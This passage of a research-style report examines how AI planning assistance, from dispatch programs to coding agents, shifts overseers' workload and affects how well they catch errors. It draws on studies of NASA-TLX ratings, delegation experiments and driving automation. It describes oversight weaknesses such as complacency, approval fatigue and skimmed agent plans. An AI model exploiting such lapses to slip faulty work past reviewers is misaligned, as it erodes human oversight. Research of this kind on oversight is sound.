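# Cognitive load effects of AI planning assistance on the quality of human oversight

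## Planning assistance, workload and oversight: the terms and measures

Planning assistance is help from a machine that proposes or chooses a course of action, whether or not the machine also carries it out. Aircraft flight computers, hospital decision aids and AI agents that write software all provide it. Usually a person, called the overseer, remains responsible for noticing and correcting the machine's mistakes. Research on how automation affects overseers developed in the 1970s and 1980s in the field of human factors, where it focused on pilots. It now also covers people who supervise agents built on language models.

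An ambulance dispatcher on a night shift has four calls waiting and three ambulances free. She used to decide herself where to send each ambulance. Now a program puts a finished plan on her screen within seconds, and she approves or changes it. Tonight the plan sends an ambulance over a bridge that the city closed at six o'clock, and the closure notice is in another window. A programmer is in much the same position when a coding agent presents a finished plan that misreads a requirement.

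When a program does the planning for a dispatcher, she can spend the effort she saves on looking for closed bridges, on phone calls, or on nothing in particular. Researchers need fairly exact terms to determine whether the freed capacity goes into better oversight, because "she wasn't paying attention" can describe several different failures.

### Where planning assistance sits in a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages. In the dispatch room, the program first gathers information, including the callers' details and the position of each ambulance. Second, it analyses the information to estimate how ill each patient is and how long each drive will take. Third, it chooses an action, here an assignment of ambulances to calls.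 Fourth, it carries out the action by sending orders to the crews. A machine can do everything at one stage and nothing at the next, so a program might rank the patients unaided and leave the whole assignment to the dispatcher.

Planning assistance belongs to the third stage, choosing an action. It usually relies on automated information gathering and analysis, and it may extend to carrying out the action.

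Within each stage the machine can have more or less authority. At the third stage, a program with little authority lists several possible assignments, and one with more recommends a single assignment. Under management by consent, the program acts only after the dispatcher approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless she vetoes the plan, perhaps within thirty seconds. At the top of the scale it acts alone. The degree of automation rises as the machine works later in the chain and as its authority grows. This gives only a ranking, and nobody has a good way of saying whether a program with full authority over diagnosis is more automated than one that only suggests treatments. Still, the ranking is enough to state the degree-of-automation trade-off, or lumberjack effect, which is the finding that more automation improves routine work but worsens recovery when the automation fails.

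Parasuraman and his co-authors also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists the functions of a supervisor as planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Planning assistance takes over much of the planning, but the dispatcher still monitors, diagnoses and intervenes, now with a plan she did not make. How much of each she does depends on her role. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) sorted experiments by whether people responded to a machine's proposals, supervised machines at work, or only monitored them.

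### Workload, awareness and lapses of checking

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Psychologists have defined that limit in different ways, which Babaei, Dingler and colleagues review in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025). In Daniel Kahneman's 1973 model, attention is a single supply that people divide among their tasks as they like, and performance fails when the tasks together demand more than the supply. Christopher Wickens later argued that seeing and hearing draw on different supplies, and so do spatial and verbal work. On his account, the dispatcher can study the map more easily while listening to a crew on the radio than while reading a message from them.

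Beyond that, definitions of mental workload differ, and Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 of them. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, defines it as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance, so two dispatchers facing the same four calls can have quite different workloads. This definition broadly fits the idea of workload as a share of capacity. "Cognitive load" has a separate history in research on learning, and Babaei and colleagues object to using the two terms interchangeably, but this report uses them to mean the same thing.

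Two further terms help describe workload that is too high or too low for an overseer. Verification load is the mental work of checking output that someone or something else produced. If the dispatcher has to retrace every route before she can trust the plan, checking it may take as much effort as planning did. Underload is a level of demand so low that attention to the task falls.

Situation awareness concerns what the dispatcher knows, not how hard she is working. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels. At the first, perception, the dispatcher sees the closure notice and the position of ambulance 7. At the second, comprehension, she understands that the closed bridge is on ambulance 7's route. At the third, projection, she foresees that the crew will have to turn back and will reach the patient late. She can fail at any level, for instance by reading the notice but never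 connecting it with the plan.

It would be unfair to blame the dispatcher for not knowing something nobody told her. Charles Billings, in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), discusses the distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. If the notice was on her screen and she overlooked it, her actual awareness fell short of the attainable, and Billings would look to her training or to how the display presents information. If the city never told the dispatch room about the bridge, even a perfect dispatcher would not have known about it.

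AI agents add a further difficulty because what the overseer must be aware of keeps changing. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that an agent can revise its steps during a run, and that its behaviour can shift between runs after a model update or a change in the tools it may use. A programmer who understood the plan when she approved it may be wrong about it ten minutes later, even if she remembers what she approved, because the agent has since revised it.

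Suppose now that the dispatcher's workload is moderate and the notice is there to be read. Three more things can still go wrong.

Vigilance is the ability to keep attending to rare signals over a long watch, and the vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting them as the watch goes on. In her sixth hour, the dispatcher still opens the closures window for every plan, as she did in the first, but she overlooks the notice.

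Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The dispatcher here is alert, but she has stopped opening the closures window because the last three hundred plans were fine. Whether that counts as complacency depends on how often the plans are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does. If the program errs once in a million plans, skipping the window might be sensible, and it would be unfair to call her complacent.

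Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of looking for evidence. Suppose a crew member radios that he has heard something about the bridge. The dispatcher could check with one click, but she answers that the system has routed him that way. Or she reasons that the program would have flagged a closure, and takes the lack of a warning as proof that the road is open. Automation bias and complacency are hard to tell apart in practice, since both involve a check that she did not make. Complacency describes how much she checks over many plans, while automation bias describes what she uses in place of evidence when she decides about one.

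Ambulance 7 drives to a closed bridge in every version of the story, so finding out why requires measuring something besides the outcome.

### Measuring workload

The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the agency's Ames Research Center. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it. People rate six things:

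- mental demand: how much mental and perceptual activity the task required
- physical demand: how much physical activity it required
- temporal demand: how much time pressure they felt
- performance: how successful they think they were
- effort: how hard they had to work to perform as they did
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt, as against secure and content

Each rating runs from 0 to 100. In the full procedure in NASA's manual, people also pick, from each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

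Say the dispatcher's weights are 5 for mental demand, 4 for temporal demand, 3 for effort, 2 for performance, 1 for frustration and 0 for physical demand. Her ratings, in the same order, are 70, 80, 60, 30, 40 and 5. The weighted sum is 950 and the score is about 63. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that many researchers omit the weights and take the plain average, which is 47.5 for the same ratings. Babaei and colleagues regard the weighting as obsolete and recommend the plain average. Either method is defensible, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know which one each study used.

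Hart and Staveland themselves warn that a score like this cannot show on its own where the load came from. That is a serious gap for research on oversight, because a dispatcher who makes plans and a dispatcher who checks them might both score 50. People also usually answer from memory after the task, and one rating covers a whole shift, so a quiet night with fifteen very hard minutes may look like a night of steady moderate work. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, which means that the units are unequal and a score of 80 is not a third more workload than a score of 60. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of decision aids for industrial managers, treats its own scores as perceived workload only, which seems right, because a dispatcher who never noticed the bridge can honestly report a light load and a good performance.

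Ratings can also reflect events outside the task. In Garland and Endsley's edited volume, Gary Reid describes a participant who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday. He rated it far more demanding the second time, on a different workload scale, after spending the weekend ill in bed. Reid leaves open whether the illness biased the measurement or actually raised the workload.

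Secondary tasks measure workload without a questionnaire. The researcher gives the dispatcher a small extra job, such as pressing a key whenever a light at the edge of the console changes colour, and tells her to put the dispatching first. If capacity is limited, the light gets only the attention that dispatching leaves over, so slow or missed key presses indicate a heavy load. The extra job may disturb the main one, however. It can also miss load that draws on a different supply of attention. If Wickens is right that such separate supplies exist, the dispatcher may do well on a listening task while her visual attention is full. And a quick key press shows only that she had attention to spare, not whether she would have used it on the plan if there had been no light.

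Babaei and colleagues stress that these measures often don't rise and fall together, and some researchers have concluded that "workload" is a name for whatever a given instrument records. Even if that is too pessimistic, the claim that an assistant "reduced workload" means little unless we know how the researchers measured it.

### Measuring situation awareness

Endsley's own technique is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks participants questions at all three levels, such as where ambulance 7 is, whether it can reach the patient by its planned route, and which call will still be waiting in ten minutes. The researcher compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, so participants don't have to judge their own awareness.

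Most of the rules in Endsley's chapter of the 1995 volume are meant to stop people from preparing. Freezes happen at random times, but never in the first three to five minutes or within a minute of each other. The questions are a random sample from everything the job requires a person to know, because people who expect questions about bridges will start watching bridges and may become less aware of something else. Someone must first analyse the job in detail to draw up the questions.

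A common concern is that the freezes themselves change behaviour. Endsley tested this with six experienced former military fighter pilots, who flew a total of 90 simulated combat missions. The pilots knew there would be no freeze in a third of the missions, expected one that never came in another third, and expected and experienced one in the rest. Kills and losses did not differ significantly between the conditions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test with six pilots could easily miss a modest effect.

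SAGAT has other limits. It needs a simulator, because a real ambulance service can't be paused. It also tests what a person remembers while the screen is blank. A dispatcher who can't recall the closure but knows which window to open to find it would score badly, though she might still catch the error.

### Measuring oversight quality

Oversight quality is how often the overseer detects real errors, corrects them in time and leaves correct work alone. It is narrower than meaningful human control, in which a person has the knowledge, power and time to determine what the machine does and can fairly be held responsible for it.

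The most direct way to measure the quality of oversight is to plant known errors in the machine's output and count how many the overseer catches. Records of ordinary work can't provide a reliable count because they omit the errors that everyone missed. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the machine's own. They may also be much more frequent. An experimenter with limited time may plant an error in every tenth plan when the real program errs once in a thousand, and watching for frequent errors is very different from watching for rare ones. In live work, someone must also be ready to catch any planted error the overseer misses.

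Each plan then has one of four outcomes. A faulty plan the dispatcher stops is a hit, and one she approves is a miss. A sound plan she stops is a false alarm, and one she approves is a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the proportion of faulty plans she stops, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of sound plans she stops.

Measuring oversight requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose two dispatchers each review 200 plans, 20 of them faulty. The first stops 16 of the faulty plans and 18 of the 180 sound ones, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The second stops 19 faulty plans and 63 sound ones, for rates of 95% and 35%. Signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing such results, separates the ability to tell faulty plans from sound ones from the readiness to object. Its measure of ability, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where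 z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations along the normal curve. The dispatchers score about 2.1 and 2.0, so they are almost equally good at telling the plans apart, although the hit rates alone would suggest that the second is much better. The second dispatcher simply stops more plans. Which dispatcher a service should prefer depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless delay.

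A hit can still come too late. Correction time runs from when evidence of the error becomes available, here the closure notice, until a workable new order reaches the crew. The deadline is the last turning before the bridge. If the first dispatcher got only 12 of her 16 catches corrected before that point, her rate of timely correction is 12 out of 20, or 60%, although her hit rate is 80%. Programmers often have more time, since they can undo a bad edit days afterwards, unless the agent has already deleted something that had no backup.

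## What delegation removes from the workload and what it adds

A programmer who delegates a feature to a coding agent no longer has to work out how to build it or write most of the code. But she has to tell the agent what she wants, monitor it while it runs, check the result and fix whatever is wrong. These new tasks may not require less effort than building the feature herself.

Delegation fairly clearly reduces the work people used to do themselves. Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. The engineers' focus had moved from creating code to verifying it, and Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what an AI produces. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) provides a more direct measure by comparing programming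 with and without a language model. Writing code by hand made up 99.3% of implementation activity without the model and 48.2% with it. Of the 16 participants who left implementation to the model, 11 then reviewed its code by hand, partly to check whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

Delegation can add more work than it removes. A software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that reviewing AI code which looked correct but contained subtle mistakes "took longer than writing the feature from scratch". Another, in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), reads results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and finds the work harder with AI than without. Remarks like these show that delegation can raise the load, but not how often it does.

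### The workload sum

It helps to write the exchange as a sum. If the programmer builds the feature herself, her load is

F + X,

where F is the work of forming a plan and X the work of executing it. If she delegates, it is

S + M + V + p × R,

where S is specifying the goal, M is monitoring the agent, V is verifying the output (the verification load), R is repairing it, and p is the probability that she finds something to repair. Delegation lowers her load when the second total is smaller than the first.

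To add up the workloads of different jobs, we first multiply each by the time the job lasts. One effort-minute is a minute of work at full capacity, so ten minutes at 60% come to 6 effort-minutes. The figures below are invented. In the routine case, the agent has good tests to run against and the request is easy to state. In the other case, the feature depends on rules that the programmer knows but nobody has written down.

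| | Building it herself | Delegating, routine feature | Delegating, unwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the plan | 20 min at 80% = 16 | | |
| Executing it | 60 min at 50% = 30 | | |
| Specifying | | 5 min at 80% = 4 | 15 min at 80% = 12 |
| Monitoring | | 10 min at 20% = 2 | 10 min at 20% = 2 |
| Verifying | | 15 min at 60% = 9 | 40 min at 70% = 28 |
| Repair, when needed | | 30 min at 80% = 24 | 40 min at 80% = 32 |
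| Probability of repair | | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected total | 46 | 21 | 58 |

Delegation more than halves the load of the routine feature but adds about a quarter to the load of the feature with unwritten rules. A better agent would help by reducing repairs, but the benefit also depends on the load of specifying, monitoring and verifying. For the routine feature, these add up to 15, so delegation would reduce the load even if every result needed repair, which would add 24 for a total of 39. For the feature with unwritten rules, they add up to 42, so delegation would reduce the load only if fewer than one in eight results needed repair.

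Total effort can also fall without the work feeling any lighter. Building the routine feature herself takes the programmer 80 minutes at an average workload of about 58%, while delegating it takes an expected 37.5 minutes at 56%. A questionnaire about workload might show no difference, although she has spent less than half the effort. If she then uses the time she saved to delegate a second feature, her total rises to 42 effort-minutes, nearly as much as building one feature herself.

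People do seem to fill the time. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied employees at one American technology company, who took on more tasks and worked faster and for more hours after adopting AI, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. The company had not made them use it. Elsewhere the pressure comes from above, and one participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* reported getting more work and less time because the bosses now expected everything faster. (How many agents a person can supervise effectively at once, the fan-out, is a further limit.)

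The total also falls if the programmer checks less carefully. Suppose that half of the agent's features with unwritten rules contain a fault, and that she skims each for 10 minutes instead of checking it for 40, and so finds only one fault in five. Verification then takes 7 effort-minutes, the probability of repair drops to 0.1, and her expected total falls from 58 to about 24. A workload measure would show a large improvement, even though 40% of these features go out with a fault. Approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with less and less scrutiny because nearly all are harmless, would also lower the total. A lower workload can therefore be counted as an improvement only if someone has also measured oversight quality.

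### An experiment with plans that people could edit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both. In the study, 248 online participants worked with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while others could not change it. In both conditions, the agent carried out the plan alone for some participants. For the rest, it proposed one action at a time, and the participant approved the action, commented on it or chose another. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, all with the same six tasks. The agent's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws. Its plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were sound.

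Involvement increased participants' workload. On the NASA-TLX, which they filled in after the last task, involvement in planning had significant effects on mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, and involvement in execution had significant effects on effort and self-rated performance. Follow-up comparisons confirmed the increase. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the experiment only compares ways of delegating. It doesn't show whether a person who edits the plan and approves each action still works less than one who books the flights without the agent.

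The next table shows what He and colleagues found about the results. Plans are rated from 1 to 5. In each pair of ratings after editing, the first is for the group that only edited plans and the second is for the group that also supervised execution.

| Task | Plan rating, unedited | Plan rating after editing | Correct result, fully automatic | Correct, edited plan only | Correct, supervised execution only | Correct, did both |
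|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

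In the three tasks where the original plan was perfect, participants who could edit it made it worse, and all three drops were statistically significant. In the alarm task, the worse plans also led to worse results. Editing helped in the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step. It could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened unless a participant split the step. Supervising execution helped most in the trip task. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and an attentive participant could overrule it. Even so, more than three quarters of the supervised trips went wrong. Averaged over all six tasks, the groups did not differ significantly in correct results.

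Getting involved in planning took people effort, and it fixed plans in some tasks but introduced new faults in others. Participants would have benefited from knowing which plans needed work, but few could tell. He et al. asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that had the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. Trust in the plans was calibrated about half the time in every group. Trust in the execution was calibrated about 65% of the time, whether or not people had supervised it.

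The figures for individual tasks look worse. In the two groups that could not edit plans, people distrusted an average of about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones across the tasks. If we treat distrust as an objection, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and d′ is roughly zero. This is a little unfair to the participants, because the ratings of the plans were poor predictors of whether they would work. The flawed credit-card plan usually worked, and the perfect trip plan usually failed. But the unedited currency plan failed every time, and 80 to 89% of the people who saw it trusted it. Involvement in planning made people less confident in the plans but no better at telling good ones from bad.

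The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is old by 2026 standards. Even with a perfect plan, it got about a third of the tasks wrong, and in nearly half of those failures it could not produce a valid action at some step. These error rates are therefore not a suitable value of p for a current agent. The way people handle a plausible plan may still carry over. If newer agents write sound plans more often, their users will more often be in the position of the participants with the alarm task, who had little to gain from editing the plan and something to lose. But someone actually taking the trip to Japan might check the itinerary more carefully than a paid participant did.

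### Coding assistants and verification load

In *When Help Hurts*, Guangrui Fan, Dandan Liu, Lihu Pan and Rui Zhang tried to directly measure the work of checking and repairing. CHI 2026 map's review of the same name describes an experiment with 60 participants and three Python tasks. Fan and colleagues compared suggestions inside the code, a chat window, structured prompts and no AI. They used the same language model for all three kinds of help, so that any difference between them came from the interface.

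With an assistant, people reported a lower workload, finished sooner and wrote more correct code, but their stress and fatigue rose from task to task. Fan and colleagues built an index of verification load from traces of what people did: failures, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, pauses, and switches. The index accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue.

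This index mixes V and p × R from the workload sum, since failures and rewriting belong to repair as much as to checking. The direction of cause is also unclear. A tired programmer pauses more and makes more mistakes, so fatigue might raise the index as well as result from what it measures. The review gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and most of the evidence comes from a single session with short tasks that had known right answers. Still, the review gives a reason to distrust a workload rating from the first half hour with a new tool.

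*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a field study of programmers using GitHub's Copilot, found that they reported lower workload when they used only the chat or only the suggestions inside the code, but not when they combined the two. When they chose how to work, they rated tasks with AI as more demanding than tasks without it. This could mean that AI adds load when nobody restricts its use, but it could equally mean that people turn to AI for their harder tasks. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

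Reaction times suggest that workload ratings miss some of the added load. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students study six pieces of Java code, three of them with access to Google's Gemini. As a secondary task, the students pressed a button on one finger whenever a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed, which happened every few seconds. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with the AI, which points to a heavier load, although their workload ratings did not change. The comparison excludes moments when students were typing to the AI, which would have inflated the difference.

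The students then answered questions about the code without the AI, and their reactions were still about 7% slower after the AI-assisted readings. They may have understood less while reading and had to make up for it, but scores were near the maximum either way, so the quiz could hardly have detected poorer understanding. The students were novices, and the AI explained code rather than planning. Still, an experienced developer who asks a chatbot to explain an agent's changes is doing much the same thing, and may not notice the extra effort afterward.

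### The "brain fry" survey

Public discussion of these burdens in 2026 has drawn heavily on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues published the results in *Harvard Business Review* as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. Among the AI users, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The rate was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

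*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that surveyed workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. Self-reported productivity was higher with up to three AI tools and fell sharply with four or more. According to BCG's summary, AI helps people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks, as one would expect if it removes a lot of X and adds little V.

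The survey is good evidence that a noticeable minority of workers feel worn out and connect the feeling with AI. It is weaker evidence that oversight causes the fatigue, because companies may give the most AI to oversee to workers whose jobs would tire them anyway. Asking people whether they have ever had a named ailment also tends to find some who say they have. Ratings can err in the other direction too, as the students with the buzzing motors show, so a 14% difference in reported effort can't be counted as 14% more load. The survey didn't count the mistakes these workers caught in the AI's output, so it doesn't directly measure oversight quality.

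### Partial automation in cars

Research on driving is useful here because it includes dozens of experiments, many with several measures of workload, and because the driver's tasks are easy to separate from the machine's. Although a driver doesn't ask the car for a plan the way a programmer asks an agent for one, she does hand over execution while remaining responsible for noticing errors. Driving is therefore a fair test of whether monitoring a task is as demanding as doing it.

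In older studies of driving, automation reduced workload. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload from 0 to 100%. The average was 43.5% for manual driving and 38.6% with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car in front while the driver steers. It was 22.7% with highly automated driving, in which the car both steers and controls its speed. All 15 studies that compared highly automated with manual driving found a lower workload with automation. Drivers in highly automated cars also completed about two and a half times as many small tasks on an in-car display as in manual driving, so they had capacity to spare.

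Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, covers 41 studies with 1,482 participants. It includes only systems that steer and control speed while the driver must keep supervising. It found no overall difference in workload between partially automated and manual driving. The standardised difference was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), where 0.2 counts as small. Any reduction in the average driver's workload is therefore small.

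The level of automation may explain why the two results differ. De Winter and colleagues describe highly automated driving as not requiring the driver to watch the road all the time, so the car takes over X and removes most of M. With partial automation, M remains and seems to add about as much workload as the driver saves on steering. Two other differences make this explanation less certain. De Winter and colleagues counted any system that controlled both steering and speed as highly automated, so some of their drivers may have had to supervise. They also relied mainly on simulators, and on ratings for their workload averages, whereas almost half of the studies in the newer analysis took place on real roads and many used other measures.

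The effect of automation on workload depends on how workload is measured. In Vasta and Biondi's analysis, drivers rated partial automation as somewhat easier than manual driving, though not significantly so. Physiological measures such as heart rate showed no difference. Behavioural measures, nearly all of them reaction times in the same kind of detection task that White and colleagues used, suggested a slightly higher workload with automation, by 0.13. Slower reactions could mean that drivers, like the students, work harder than they realise, but Vasta and Biondi warn that people may also react slowly because they have too little to do. The warning applies to the students as well, although a person reading code with a chatbot open is less likely to have too little to do than one watching a car drive itself. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias.

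In studies that gave drivers a second task in both modes, they rated manual driving as harder than partly automated driving, with a difference of 0.58. Without a second task, there was no significant difference. Automation apparently makes it easier to do something else while driving, and across the studies drivers looked at the road less and at other things more when it was on. Much of the capacity that automation freed did not go into supervising it.

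### Average load and its timing

None of these averages show when the load arrives. The workload sum includes p × R, the average repair effort, but in practice a programmer either has a whole repair to make or none. With the routine feature, she spends 15 effort-minutes three times out of four and 39 when a repair is needed. With the unwritten rules, she spends 42 without a repair and 74 with one, and she can't know in advance which it will be.

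Repairs may also be needed when the dispatcher is busiest. The ambulance program is most likely to be wrong on a night when something unusual has happened, such as a bridge closure, and unusual nights tend to be busy. Say a dispatcher works ten hours, eight quiet and two busy. Without the program, her workload is 30% in the quiet hours and 80% in the busy ones, an average of 40%. With it, her workload drops to 10% in the quiet hours but rises to 95% in the busy ones, because calls arrive faster than she can check the plans, and each closure requires her to enter a new restriction, which produces another plan to check. Her average workload falls to 27%, so a manager who looked only at the average would call the program a success. But in the busy hours, when surprises are most likely, her spare capacity has fallen from 20% to 5%.

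Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airliners in the 1980s, called this pattern clumsy automation. A flight computer saves pilots work in cruise, when they have little to do anyway. But if air traffic control changes the runway shortly before landing, the pilots may have to reprogram the computer during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

Programmers can run into a similar problem. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review the plans of coding agents, and six described skimming, limiting their time or passing plans through. One of them had skipped a section of a plan and said that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment, when new code goes into use. Felder and colleagues then built a tool that breaks a plan into parts which developers can question and edit before the agent writes any code. In a comparison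 with the planning modes of existing agents, 16 developers spent longer on review with the tool and reported more control. The tool therefore increases V, but developers do the extra work when they can still take their time.

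## Routine performance and recovery from failure at different degrees of automation

The workload sum assumes that a repair takes the same effort whoever made the plan, which probably underestimates the effort of repairing a delegated plan. A programmer who planned a feature herself knows why each part is there, while one who approved an agent's plan may have to work that out before she can fix anything. If so, the repair term R grows as the machine takes over more of the task, and an assistant that saves effort when it works adds effort when it fails. The general version of this claim is the degree-of-automation trade-off, nicknamed the lumberjack effect after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

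### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. It covers 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

The experiments measured performance in different ways. One timed how long people took to identify a fault, and another counted correct decisions. Few reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her co-authors used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly in performance shared a rank.

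Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Each pair of conditions scores +1 if people did better in the more automated condition and −1 if they did worse. Tau is the total score divided by the number of pairs. Three conditions make three pairs, so if people did better with more automation in two pairs and worse in one, tau is 1/3. Shared ranks require a small correction. Tau ranges from −1, when performance got worse with every step up in automation, to 1, when it improved with every step.

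The overall values are plain averages over the experiments that measured each outcome:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) | How the experiments split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | < .001 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no difference |
| Return to manual | 9 | −.34 | .031 | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 little or no difference |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 | 2 higher, 6 lower, 4 no difference |
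| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 | 2 better, 5 worse, 4 no difference |

If we ignore ties, a tau of .51 means that the more automated of two conditions gave better routine performance about three times in four. A tau of −.34 means that it gave worse recovery about two times in three. Tau does not measure the size of these differences, so an experiment in which more automation delayed recovery by a second can have the same tau as one in which it led people to lose control of the plant.

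The evidence that automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for its drawbacks. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is legitimate when a theory makes a clear prediction, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the routine performance result significant at the usual .05 level. The workload result narrowly misses that level even with a one-tailed test.

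Results also vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. For workload, tau ranges from −1 to .91. In one experiment with uninhabited aircraft, more automation made even routine performance worse. Part of this variation may come from the method, which counts a real difference as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it. The true trends could therefore be stronger than the averages.

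In the meta-analysis, "return to manual" covers only resuming a task after the automation has broken down completely, as when the dispatch program crashes and the dispatcher has to assign ambulances by hand. The closed bridge is a different problem, because the program is still running but has produced a bad plan. When participants followed wrong advice like this, the meta-analysis counted it as a sign of poor situation awareness and grouped it with results from direct tests such as SAGAT. As a result, none of its averages isolates how often people catch a faulty plan, which is the figure an overseer's employer would most like to know.

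### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected or carried out actions. The trade-off was much steeper in these six, with an average tau of .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance.

In the four-stage framework, this boundary lies just before the third stage, where planning assistance begins. A program that proposes which ambulance to send is past the boundary, even if the dispatcher can reject every proposal.

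Onnasch and her co-authors attribute the difference to the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. A dispatcher who decides to send ambulance 7 has to think about its route, so she will know something about that route if she later has to change it. The researchers therefore recommend that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern. They found no intermediate degree of automation below which people get its benefits without becoming worse at recovering from failures.

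The explanation is plausible, but very little evidence supports the −.90. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual, with taus of −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis identified the boundary after the results were known, so it is better treated as a good hypothesis than as an established threshold.

An experiment on target detection fits the hypothesis. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer either did the whole job or only located and identified the target, leaving weapon release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of the release. Their tracking was worst with no automation, so partial automation preserved some of the routine benefit. However, faster responses on a monitoring task don't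 show that pilots would recover better after the computer picked the wrong target.

### Recovery in simulated air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested systems on both sides of the boundary with a much larger sample. In the study, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. They had to find pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other and prevent each conflict by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

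Half of the students used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft flying towards each other's paths at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students still had to judge which would conflict. The other half used a higher degree of automation, which identified the conflicts and changed the altitudes itself. Both systems handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly (80% reliability) and failed on the same six.

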